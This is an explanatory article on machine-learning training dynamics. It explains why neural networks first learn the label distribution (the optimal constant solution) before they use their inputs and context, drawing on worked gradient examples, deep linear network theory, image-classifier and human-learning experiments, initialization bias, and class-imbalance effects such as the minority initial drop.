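# Why neural networks learn the most frequent answer before they learn to use context

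## What does it mean to learn the most frequent answer first?

A neural network is a program whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Near the start of training, many networks give almost the same output for every input, and that output matches how often each answer occurs in the examples. If a network is learning to tell cats from dogs and has nine cat pictures for every dog picture, it may for a while rate every picture, including those of dogs, as about 90% likely to show a cat. Its output begins to depend on the picture only later, and it learns to use context later still. Context here means some further part of the data that determines which answer to an ambiguous input is right.

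Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) described the first of these stages in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They observed it in simplified linear networks, in convolutional networks (a common design for images) trained on handwritten digits, and in people who practised a similar task over three days.

### How a network learns from examples

The basic unit of a network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results together with another number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, treat a bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Because that input never changes, a bias contributes the same amount to the total whatever the other inputs are. If every other weight in a network were zero,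 the biases alone would still produce an output, and it would be the same for every input.

In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the scores $o_1, o_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Every $p_j$ is positive, and together they add up to 1. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Equal scores give equal probabilities, and a network with small random weights starts with roughly equal scores. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a study of networks learning clock arithmetic, uses this fact: with small enough starting weights, each of the $p$ possible answers gets a probability close to $1/p$. If there are two possible answers, each gets a probability of about 1/2.

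Training needs a measure of how bad the network's current outputs are. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy loss. The loss on a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, and the loss on a dataset is the average over its examples. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 when the correct answer got probability 1, 0.693 nats when it got 1/2, and 2.303 nats when it got 1/10. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

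The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) proves. Suppose the answers occur with probabilities $p$ and the network outputs $q$. The logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log(q/p)$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$. With the averages taken under $p$, the average of $q/p$ is the sum of $q$, which is 1. Since $\log 1 = 0$, the average of $\log(q/p)$ is at most 0, so no $q$ has a lower cross-entropy than $q = p$. The excess loss from using some other $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

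Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. Hanada compares it to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark with a ball: put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. The position of the ball stands for the current weights and biases $\theta$, and the height of the ground for the loss $J$. Each step is

$$\theta \rightarrow \theta - \epsilon \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}$$

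where $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. If the step is small enough, the loss falls by about $\epsilon$ times the squared length of the gradient. Steep ground therefore gives fast progress and nearly flat ground gives almost none. The procedure uses only the local slope, with no view of whether a deeper valley lies elsewhere. In practice most training estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

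For softmax with cross-entropy, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's score is the probability the network gave that answer, minus 1 if the answer was correct. For a bias term added directly to the score, the slope averaged over the dataset is therefore the network's average probability for that answer minus the answer's share of the data. The bias stops changing when those two numbers are equal, a condition that doesn't involve the content of any particular input.

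Most current language models use a design called the transformer. It represents each word or word fragment in a text as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads compute how strongly each position should draw on the others and mix information accordingly. This is how one word can affect the prediction made at another.

### The constant solution

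Suppose a network had to give one fixed output for every input. The best it could do is the constant solution: the single prediction with the lowest average loss over the training data,

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula at all. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, introduced the name "optimal constant solution" while studying something else, the outputs of fully trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. What the constant solution looks like depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy it is the overall distribution of labels, which follows from the proof above with $p$ set to the label shares. Under squared error, the loss that Rubruck and colleagues mostly used, it is the average of the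 target outputs.

A small example shows how much a network can gain this way. In it, 90% of the data has label A and 10% has label B. The table gives the loss for four constant predictions, and the accuracy from choosing the label with the higher predicted probability.

| Probability given to A / B | Loss on each A | Loss on each B | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% (ties broken at random) |
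| 70% / 30% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.441 | 90% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 99% / 1% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 | 90% |

An untrained network starts near the first row. The average slope of the loss there is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 with respect to A's score and +0.4 with respect to B's, so gradient descent raises A's score and lowers B's. If only the output biases could change, this would continue until A's score exceeded B's by the logarithm of 9, about 2.2, which gives exactly the 90/10 split. The average loss would by then have dropped from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, a 53% reduction that doesn't depend on the inputs.

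As the average loss falls, the network becomes much worse on the minority class (the rare label, here B) than it was before training. The loss on each A example falls from 0.693 to 0.105, but the loss on each B example more than triples, from 0.693 to 2.303. At the constant solution, B examples make up a tenth of the data and about 71% of the remaining loss. Training is going well by the measure it minimizes, so someone watching only the average curve would not see the decline on B.

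The size of the early gain depends on class imbalance, meaning how unequal the label shares are. If A and B each made up half the data, the constant solution would be 50/50, with a loss of 0.693, the same as the untrained guess. A network could be at the constant solution from the first step, and the loss curve would show no early drop. We could still see that its outputs were the same for every input.

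### Matching the distribution and naming the majority class

People often use "learning the most frequent answer" to describe two different behaviours. One is matching the label distribution, such as giving A a probability of 90% for every input when 90% of the labels are A. The other is naming the majority class every time, such as always answering "A". A model that matches the label distribution also names the majority class when its probabilities are turned into a single answer, usually by picking the highest. Many other constant predictions produce the same answers, such as giving A a probability of 51% for every input.

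Three rows of the table have the same accuracy but quite different losses, so 90% accuracy on such data cannot establish that a network has reached the constant solution or rule out overshoot. The 99/1 prediction has a higher average loss than the 70/30 one, and a network that gave A a probability of exactly 1 would have infinite loss, because it would give the correct answer a probability of 0 on every B example. Cross-entropy training pushes a network with constant outputs towards the label shares and away from certainty.

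Accuracy also depends on how the network's output is turned into an answer. If the network drew its answer at random from its 90/10 output, it would answer "A" nine times in ten and be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), against 90% for always answering "A". People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call probability matching, when they choose each option about as often as it is rewarded. Rubruck and colleagues compared human learners, who clicked buttons, with networks, which produced continuous values. To make the two comparable, they converted the network outputs into yes-or-no responses at random, with larger outputs more likely to become a yes. Keeping only the strongest response would have discarded much of what they wanted to compare.

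The gap between the two behaviours widens when there are many possible answers. "The" is the most common word in English, but it makes up only about 5% of ordinary text. A language model at the constant solution would therefore give "the" a probability of about 5% at every position and spread the rest over the other words in its vocabulary. If it had to output a single word, it would output "the" every time and nearly always be wrong. Its probabilities would still be far better than a uniform guess over tens of thousands of words.

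### From a constant answer to the use of context

The constant solution is the first of three stages. The network then begins to make simple use of the input, and later to use context. The difference between the last two stages is easiest to see with an ambiguous input, which is compatible with several answers until more of the data is considered. In *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel give the example "they can can a can", where "can" is a modal verb, then a main verb, then a noun.

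If a network that labels each word's part of speech follows this order, it starts at the constant solution, where it gives every word the same probabilities: the overall shares of nouns, verbs and so on. Next it learns separate probabilities for each word. "Can" is most often a modal verb, so that label gets most of the probability, but all three occurrences in the sentence still get the same probabilities. This is a marginal prediction, which averages over the context. Finally the network uses the neighbouring words to make a conditional prediction, and labels "can" a noun in "a can". Both earlier predictions are the best available averages over what the network does not yet use, which is the whole input for the constant solution and only the context for the marginal prediction.

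Some tasks have no useful middle stage. In the logical operation XOR, the answer is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Knowing only one input leaves the odds at 50/50, so a network gains nothing by responding to either input without the other as context. Hanada trains a tiny network on the four possible cases, using squared error, and finds that 100,000 steps give a good result only about once in three or four attempts. The network can represent the solution, but gradient descent from a random start often fails to find it.

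There is broader evidence that networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) describes it as a universal theme of gradient-based training, in both image classification and next-word prediction. Lecture notes by Theodosis, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, measure it by comparing a network with a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs. The linear classifier can account for all of the network's performance until near the point in training where the linear classifier can improve no further. The notes add that the features learned early are predictive as well as simple. Most of this work compares simpler uses of the input with more complex ones, so it supports the later part of the learning order. The constant solution comes one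 step earlier, when the network uses no features at all.

Stages of this kind often appear in the loss curve as plateaus, stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls. Maleknia and Sato describe the gradient staying close to zero for a long period and then suddenly growing. One common cause is a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. A mountain pass has this shape. The ground is level at the top, so a ball placed nearby barely moves at first, even though a valley lies on either side.

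*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) summarises research in which networks with small starting weights move from one saddle point to the next during training. The loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops, and the function the network computes grows more complex with each drop. Researchers have proved results of this kind for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data, but the question remains open for the whole course of training in deeper networks. *Position* (2025), a position paper on simplified linear models, interprets a drop as the point when the network finishes learning one feature, and a plateau as the wait before the next. In its model, the network learns skills earlier if the data require them more often.

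### Other names, and two misleading words

Several research communities have described parts of this behaviour, using terms that overlap but differ in meaning. "Early learning of the optimal constant solution" refers only to the first stage. "Simplicity bias" covers any preference for simple functions, whether the network learns them earlier or ends up with them after training. "Incremental learning" and "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" refer to training that proceeds in steps, whatever the network learns at each one. Researchers who study people and animals describe response biases, which tend to be strongest early in learning and when the evidence is least certain.

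The word "lazy" already has two technical meanings, so it would be a confusing name for a network that gives the most common answer to every input. In the older meaning, lazy learning is storing examples and generalising only when a question arrives. Daelemans and colleagues use the term this way for methods that descend from the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones. These methods keep every rare exception among their stored examples, whereas a network at the constant solution treats every example the same.

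The newer usage comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. In lazy training, the weights barely move from their starting values, so the network behaves like a linear approximation of its initial state throughout training. The opposite is the rich regime. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, define the scale between the two by how much a network's internal representations change during training. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) also uses the term "lazy learning" for the lazy regime. The constant solution describes the network's output, which can't be inferred from how far the weights move, or vice versa.

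The word "frequency" is also ambiguous. In "the most frequent answer" it means how often something occurs. Many papers report that networks learn low frequencies first, but these are Fourier frequencies, the slow and fast waves that add up to a given function. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of sine waves and found that it fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were larger. *Frequency Principle* (2019) reports the same order in image-recognition networks, and *Spectral methods* (2026) credits both groups with the discovery.

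The two meanings overlap in one case, because a constant function has a Fourier frequency of zero. But the constant's value comes from the label counts, which Fourier analysis of the inputs does not provide. Networks also don't learn low frequencies first on every task. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) built four sets of artificial images, in each of which one class contained waves from a single frequency band. The networks learned that class first in all four sets, including the one with the highest band.

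## Why does gradient descent reach a constant answer first?

Gradient descent reaches a constant answer first mostly because a bias term gets a larger gradient than a weight that matters for only one example. Every example in the data contributes to the bias term's gradient, while only that one example contributes to the weight's.

Take the 90/10 data again, and strip the network down to the simplest thing that could learn it. There are $N$ examples, and each arrives as a one-hot input: a list of $N$ numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, which sits in a different position for each example. The inputs then have nothing in common. The network has no hidden layer, and its score for label $j$ on example $i$ is

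$$o_j(i) = b_j + w_{ji}$$

Here $b_j$ is an output bias that all examples share, and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from example $i$'s own input, which affects no other example. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is the predicted probability minus 1 if the label is correct, so the slopes of the average loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_j(i) - y_j(i)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}} = \frac{1}{N}\big(p_j(i) - y_j(i)\big)$$

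where $y_j(i)$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct label of example $i$ and 0 otherwise. The bias receives the error summed over all $N$ examples. The individual weight receives one term of that sum.

Suppose $N$ is 1,000 and all parameters start at zero, so every probability is 0.5. The slope for A's bias is still −0.4, because the 900 A examples each contribute an error of −0.5 and the 100 B examples each contribute +0.5. The slope for one A example's own weight is −0.5/1,000, or −0.0005. The first step therefore changes A's score 800 times as much through the bias as through that weight, even though the B examples partly offset the A examples in the bias's slope.

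With a learning rate of 0.1, the biases bring the probability of A to 89% in about 130 steps. The weights specific to a typical B example take roughly 18,000 steps to make the network rate that example as more likely to be B than A. For most of the time in between, the network gives nearly the same answer to everything. The biases stop changing at 90/10 because the errors there, −0.1 on each of 900 A examples and +0.9 on each of 100 B examples, add up to zero. The individual errors are not zero, so the weights specific to each example keep changing and produce the rest of the learning.

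The factor of 800 is too large for most real data. Photographs of different animals share edges, colours and backgrounds, so many examples also affect the same weights. That makes useful features faster to learn than they are here. It also means that a network can change all its answers at once through these shared weights as well as through a bias term.

People who train networks had noticed the effect informally. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a practical guide by Andrej Karpathy, mentions "hockey stick" loss curves, which drop steeply and then flatten because at first the network is "basically just learning the bias". Rubruck and colleagues made the general claim and supported it with a proof and experiments.

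### Learning one mode at a time

Their theory extends a solution that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found for deep linear networks. These networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them, so a two-layer network computes $W^2W^1x$. The product of the two weight matrices is a single matrix, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can represent. But it changes how the network learns, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights. Such networks are useful to study because we can solve the equations that describe their learning.

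The solution splits the data into modes, using the singular value decomposition of the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Each mode pairs one pattern across the inputs with one pattern across the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. In a dataset about animals, one mode might pair whatever distinguishes birds from fish with properties such as having wings. The constant mode pairs the average input with the average output.

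For a single mode, let $a$ be the strength of the connection from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and $b$ the strength from there to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when the product $ab$ equals $s$. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant set by the learning rate. The size of $b$ multiplies the speed of $a$, and the reverse. If both start tiny, each holds the other back. When they are equal, their product $u = ab$ follows

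$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u)$$

The growth of $u$ is slow while $u$ is small, fastest when $u$ is half of $s$, and slow again near the end, which makes an S-shaped curve. Starting from a small value $\epsilon$, a mode needs a time of roughly $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$. Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to the strength of the mode.

Rubruck and colleagues use a slightly more general version, in which $d$ is the strength of the input pattern by itself and $a_0$ is the starting value of the product:

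$$a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Suppose one mode has strength 2 and another has strength 1, with $d = 1$ and a starting value of 0.001 for both. The formula gives these percentages of each mode's final size:

| Time constants elapsed | Mode of strength 2 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 1.9 | 50% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 13% |
| 3.5 | 99.8% | 52% |
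| 5.0 | 100% | 96% |

The stronger mode reaches half its final size after about 1.9 time constants, and the weaker one after about 3.5. At around 2.5, the network's behaviour comes almost entirely from the stronger mode. If that is the constant mode, the network then gives nearly the same output for every input. Smaller starting weights lengthen the gap. With a starting value of one millionth, the modes reach half their final size after about 3.6 and 6.9 time constants.

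To separate the modes cleanly, Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs had already been made uncorrelated and equal in variance, and that the starting weights lined up with the modes. Under these assumptions, the modes don't interfere with one another. When they dropped the alignment and used small random starting weights, linear networks still stayed close to the formula on a task with 32 input patterns and 1,000 output features. So did a network with a tanh curve in its hidden layer, although they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

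None of this says which mode is strongest. Rubruck and colleagues proved that it is the constant mode, under conditions that they stated in terms of similarity between examples. Write down the similarity of every pair of inputs in one table, and of every pair of target outputs in another. If all the entries are positive, and if every example has the same total similarity to the rest of the data in both tables, then the constant mode is the strongest and the network learns it first. (The theorem also requires that no other mode ties with it.)

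The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a 1907 result about tables of positive numbers. Such a table has one dominant pattern, whose values all have the same sign. Here every row has the same total, so "the same value for every example" is one of the table's patterns. All its other patterns must then have positive and negative values that cancel, so the constant pattern must be the dominant one.

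The 90/10 data doesn't meet the requirement of equal totals if we count two examples as similar when they have the same label. Each A example is then similar to 900 examples (counting itself) and each B example to only 100, so the theorem doesn't apply. Rubruck and colleagues did solve one imbalanced case exactly, with one example appearing twice as often as the other, but they had to give the rarer example two identifying labels to restore the balance, a construction they acknowledge looks artificial. For ordinary imbalanced classification, the case for a constant stage therefore depends on gradient arguments like the one above and on experiments.

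### Why a bias term matters even when it starts at zero

Bias terms can influence the network early in training even though programmers usually set them to zero at the start, because the slope of the loss with respect to a bias doesn't depend on the bias being large. In the worked example above, the bias was zero and still had the steepest slope in the network.

Rubruck and colleagues make the same point for deep linear networks by treating a bias in the first layer as an additional input that always equals 1. Every pair of examples shares this input, even if they have nothing else in common, so the similarity of every pair increases by the same amount. This strengthens only the constant mode.

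They also asked how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. The function that answers this is the neural tangent kernel. For a two-layer linear network with one output, wide layers and random starting weights whose variance is $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of hidden units, it comes to

$$K(x, x') = \sigma^2\,(2\,x\cdot x' + 1) + 1$$

where $x \cdot x'$ is the overlap between the inputs. The 1 inside the brackets comes from the bias in the first layer, and the 1 at the end from the bias in the output layer. With one-hot inputs and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the numbers are:

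| Bias terms in the network | Effect of a step on the example itself | Effect on any other example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0 |
| First layer only | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Both layers | 1.03 | 1.01 |

If the network has no bias terms, a training step on one example doesn't change its outputs for the others, but with both bias terms, the step moves every other output 98% as much as the output for that example. The network can then do little at this stage except move all its outputs together, and moving them towards the average label lowers the average loss.

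In the row for the first layer alone, another example receives only a third of the effect. But over 1,000 examples, the shared part of the push still adds up to much more than the individual part. Small weights in later layers hold back the first-layer bias, so it grows slowly at first, like the modes in the table above. The output bias has no weights after it, so it changes the outputs immediately.

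Shallow linear networks, with only one layer of weights, also learn the constant solution early. They follow a different equation, in which each mode approaches its final value at a speed that depends on the strength $d$ of the input pattern and not on $s$. A bias term raises $d$ for the constant pattern, so the constant solution still comes first. This stage was shorter in these networks than in the deep ones.

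### Do networks that classify images do the same?

To test whether practical networks behave like the linear networks in the proof, Rubruck and colleagues used one task throughout, a hierarchy with eight kinds of item. Each item has three labels, one from each level. Labels at the top of the hierarchy apply to more items than labels at the bottom, so some labels are much more common than others and the average target is uneven.

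In the version for convolutional networks, the items were eight randomly chosen digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The network had three convolutional layers followed by two ordinary layers, and all its bias terms started at zero. The researchers used a low learning rate to see the early steps, and trained the network from ten random starts.

They looked for the constant solution most directly by plotting one output unit's response to all the inputs. Early in training, the response rose for every digit, including those for which it should have stayed at zero. They also measured correct rejections, meaning how well the network keeps an output low when the label doesn't apply. A network at the constant solution does badly at this for common labels because it assigns them to every input. Both the outputs and the correct-rejection scores for all three levels moved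 towards the values that the constant solution would give. Linear networks with bias terms behaved the same way, but those without bias terms learned the task without this stage.

The pattern also appeared when the eight classes came from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A further test with ordinary labels used two MNIST digits, one twice as common as the other. Under cross-entropy loss, the outputs started at about 50/50, fairly close to the constant solution of 67/33, and training still brought them closer. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, has naturally uneven label shares. Networks trained on it also moved towards the constant solution early on, with both squared error and cross-entropy.

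Bias terms don't fully explain the constant solution, because convolutional networks went to it on MNIST even when Rubruck and colleagues removed every bias. The kernel formula suggests that the overlap $x \cdot x'$ between two inputs can have the same effect as the 1 that a bias supplies. Handwritten digits are all strokes near the middle of a dark square, so any two of them overlap. When the researchers computed the similarities among 100 sampled images, a single pattern dominated, and it had nearly the same value for every image. CIFAR-10 and CelebA gave similar results.

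To test this, they built a second dataset of larger images in which each digit class had its own part of the image. A 3 and a 7 then shared no lit pixels, so the overlap between classes was exactly zero, while two 3s still overlapped. Networks without bias terms no longer moved towards the constant solution on these images and behaved like the linear networks without bias terms.

This experiment is the most informative in the paper because it removes the proposed cause and the effect disappears. It also has confounds, since the new images are larger and a digit's position now reveals its class, which makes the task easier as well as less correlated. Even so, the comparison on normal images shows that the constant stage isn't only a side effect of bias terms.

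### People learning the same task

In the human version, the eight items were pictures of planets and the labels were pictures of plants. On each trial, people saw a planet and clicked the three plants they thought belonged to it. They then got full feedback and had to repeat the trial until their answer was right. The plants changed places on the screen every time, so nobody could succeed by remembering positions. Ten people practised for about an hour a day on three days.

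The participants' correct rejections at the top level of the hierarchy fell at first, as the networks' had. They began by clicking the widely shared plants too often, including for planets those plants didn't belong to. Learning the task doesn't require this drop, since linear networks without bias terms learned it without one. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly and showed the same pattern.

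The statistical evidence in the first group is modest, with a p-value of 0.033 for the difference between levels in ten people, though the replication helps. The measure is a bigger limitation, because people can click common plants too often without giving the same answer for every planet. Someone who had learned a little about each planet, and guessed the common plants whenever in doubt, would also have a low score at the top level.

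Rubruck and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the cause in people is something built in, like a bias term, or how alike all the planets look. They leave that question to studies that vary the similarity of the pictures or record brain activity.

In a later experiment, reported in *From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 87 people sorted eight cartoon bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one feature, such as "short wings are good", did better than chance but got some bees wrong. Over 48 rounds through the set, people learned the bees that fitted the simple rules sooner than the exceptions, and so did small networks with 20 hidden units.

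The researchers also estimated which rule each person used from trial to trial, and found that the rules became more sensitive to small changes in the bees as people learned. Among 20 people who mastered one version of the task, those who had relied more on a feature while learning also relied on it more afterwards, when judging bees with one feature hidden. All of this is evidence that simple rules come before complex ones, but not that learners go through a stage of giving a constant answer. In the researchers' sketch of the process, learners start by calling bees good or bad with equal probability, and the first rule they learn uses the input.

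### What if the network starts out biased?

Many untrained networks prefer one answer over the others, unlike the network described so far. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed photographs of cats and dogs through untrained convolutional networks. Networks of one design usually labelled about half the photographs "dog", while those of another usually labelled either all or none of them "dog". The researchers named this preference initial guessing bias, and it appears even when every bias term is zero.

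The design with the strong preference used ReLU, a curve that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because a ReLU unit never gives a negative output, its average over the data is above zero. Each network output is a randomly weighted sum of many such units, so it has an offset that is nearly the same for every image. The network therefore assigns most images to the class whose output has the larger offset. The other design used tanh, a curve that is symmetrical around zero and creates no such offset. Francazi and colleagues found that max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, can also create the preference, and that extra layers amplify it. Which class benefits depends on the random starting weights.

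The ratio $\gamma$ is the variance of the offsets divided by the variance that comes from the inputs. When $\gamma$ is 1, every split of the data between two classes is equally likely, and when it is above 1, lopsided splits are the most common. *When Bias Meets Trainability* (Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues, 2025) proves that in very wide networks the correlation between the signals for two unrelated inputs is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 9$ the correlation is 0.9, so the network responds to the two inputs in almost the same way. This correlation resembles the input overlap in the MNIST experiment, but here the network's layers create it.

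Avoiding such a start may make a deep network harder to train. Bassi and colleagues found that the starting weights that let gradients pass through many layers without vanishing or exploding also produce a strong preference for some classes over others. In their experiments, this preference disappeared early in training. The bias also depends on the position of normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that placing them after the ReLU gives a neutral start, while placing them before it often gives a biased one. In networks with a biased start, the accuracies on two equally common classes stayed far apart through the early part of training, much as if one class had been rare.

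A preference of this kind limits accuracy. With balanced classes, the error rate is at least the favoured class's share of the guesses minus its share of the data. If a network assigns 95% of the data to one of two equally common classes, it is wrong at least 45% of the time, so its accuracy can't exceed 55%. Training has to remove the preference before the network can do well, and Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi found that stronger preferences took longer to disappear.

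A biased start therefore gives a constant answer before any learning, and usually the wrong one. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10. Before training, the network gave one class a probability of nearly 1 for every picture. During the first pass through the data, the probabilities for all ten classes converged to about 0.1, each class's share of the data. They rose together only after that, as the network began to tell the pictures apart.

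The study measured the probability that the network gave to the correct class, averaged separately over the pictures of each class. The value of 0.1 shows that the network wasn't using the pictures effectively, because otherwise the correct class would have received more. But the ten classes were equally common, so their shares were the same as a uniform guess. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network was moving toward the label shares or just losing its initial confidence.

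Pellegrino and colleagues also repeated the training with a loss that ignores any example whose correct class has a probability of 0.1 or less. At the start, that excludes nearly every picture outside the favoured class, so the gradient should have raised the favoured class's probability further. Instead, the probability fell to about 0.1 and rebounded only later, so something besides the push towards the label shares must have lowered it. One possible cause is batch normalization in ResNet-50, whose layers keep running averages that adjust during the first batches under any loss, but the paper doesn't test this.

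### Is it universal?

Rubruck and colleagues suggest that early learning of the constant solution is "a universal learning principle" for learners that correct their errors. Their own experiments contradict this claim if it is taken literally. Linear networks without bias terms skip this stage when the inputs are uncorrelated, and convolutional networks without bias terms skip it when the classes don't overlap. Elsewhere, they say more cautiously that the stage might be inevitable in many settings.

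Balanced labels can also remove the constant stage, depending on the loss. Under cross-entropy, a network that starts by giving every class equal probability is already at the constant solution, as in the 50/50 case. Under squared error, the outputs usually start near 0, while the average target for ten balanced classes is 0.1, so the same data can still produce a small constant stage.

The evidence supports the claim that a network will learn the constant solution early if it starts away from that solution, if some shared route lets it move all its outputs together, and if the push along that route is stronger than the push towards telling inputs apart. Bias terms and overlapping inputs both supply such a route. Most practical networks have bias terms and most image collections have overlapping inputs, so the conditions are easy to meet unintentionally. A sharper test would start a network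 with high confidence in a rare class and train it on uneven labels. The label shares, a uniform guess and the network's starting preference would then be three different predictions, and the test would show which of them the network's outputs pass through.

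## What happens to rare classes in the meantime?

While a network approaches the constant solution, it gets worse at the rare classes, as it did on label B in the 90/10 example. Gradient descent lowers the average loss, and only a tenth of the examples are B, so the average can fall while the loss on B rises. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) worked out when a step that lowers the average loss will raise the loss on one class.

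### The condition for a class to improve

Split the average loss into the part that comes from A examples and the part that comes from B examples, $L = L_A + L_B$, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients. A gradient step changes the weights by $-\epsilon(g_A + g_B)$. If the step is small, B's part of the loss changes by

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\epsilon\, g_B\cdot(g_A + g_B) = -\epsilon\,\|g_B\|^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha), \qquad C = \frac{\|g_A\|}{\|g_B\|}$$

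where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. The loss on B therefore falls only if $1 + C\cos\alpha$ is positive.

If $\cos\alpha = -0.1$, the gradients are about 96° apart and only slightly opposed. When they are equally long, the expression is 0.9, and B's loss falls. When A's gradient is 60 times as long as B's, the expression is 1 − 6 = −5, and B's loss rises. A's loss falls by about 700 times as much as B's rises, so the harm to B is too small to notice in the average loss. At $C = 60$, any angle above about 91° makes B's loss rise.

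In the 90/10 example, the two classes pull the output biases in opposite directions, so $\cos\alpha = -1$. At the start, $C$ is 9, so the expression is −8. At the constant solution, where the biases stop changing, the two gradients are equally long, so the expression is zero. From there, B can improve only through weights that respond to the input.

Early in training, $C$ is roughly the imbalance ratio, because each example contributes about the same amount. Later it also depends on how well the network has learned each class. Francazi and colleagues conclude that the ratio of gradients matters more than the ratio of examples, and that two equally common classes could show a similar effect if one is harder than the other.

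### The minority initial drop

Francazi and colleagues trained a network on two classes, one with 60 times as many examples as the other. They measured recall, the share of a class's examples that the network labels correctly. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), recall rose to 100% on the majority class and dropped to 0% on the minority class. They call this the minority initial drop, and they saw it across three network designs and five datasets.

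They then changed the training rule so that each class's gradient had the same length:

$$\theta \rightarrow \theta - \epsilon\left(\frac{g_A}{\|g_A\|} + \frac{g_B}{\|g_B\|}\right)$$

This sets $C$ to 1, so a small step lowers the loss on both classes unless the gradients are exactly opposed. The gradients for the output biases alone are exactly opposed, so they cancel and the biases stay at 50/50. The drop disappeared, and after about 200 epochs the network was already doing better than plain gradient descent did at any point in 3,500 epochs.

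This is good causal evidence, since the data and the network stayed the same. Normalization also changes the length of each step, so the comparison of speeds is less reliable. But step length can't easily explain the missing drop, because $\epsilon$ doesn't affect the sign of $1 + C\cos\alpha$.

With small random batches, the drop came back despite the normalization. A batch contains few minority examples, so their gradient is a poor estimate of the gradient over the whole class. Normalization corrects the estimate's length but not its direction. Francazi and colleagues calculate that the part of a class's normalized step lost to this error is inversely proportional to the number of examples from that class in the batch. In a batch with 600 A examples and 10 B examples, B loses about 60 times as much as A if the examples are equally noisy. The drop disappeared again when they enlarged the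 minority's part of the step to make up for the loss, and also when they filled every batch with equal numbers from each class.

Imbalance also affects the order in which a network learns to tell classes apart. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. The network could tell the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare digits by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183.

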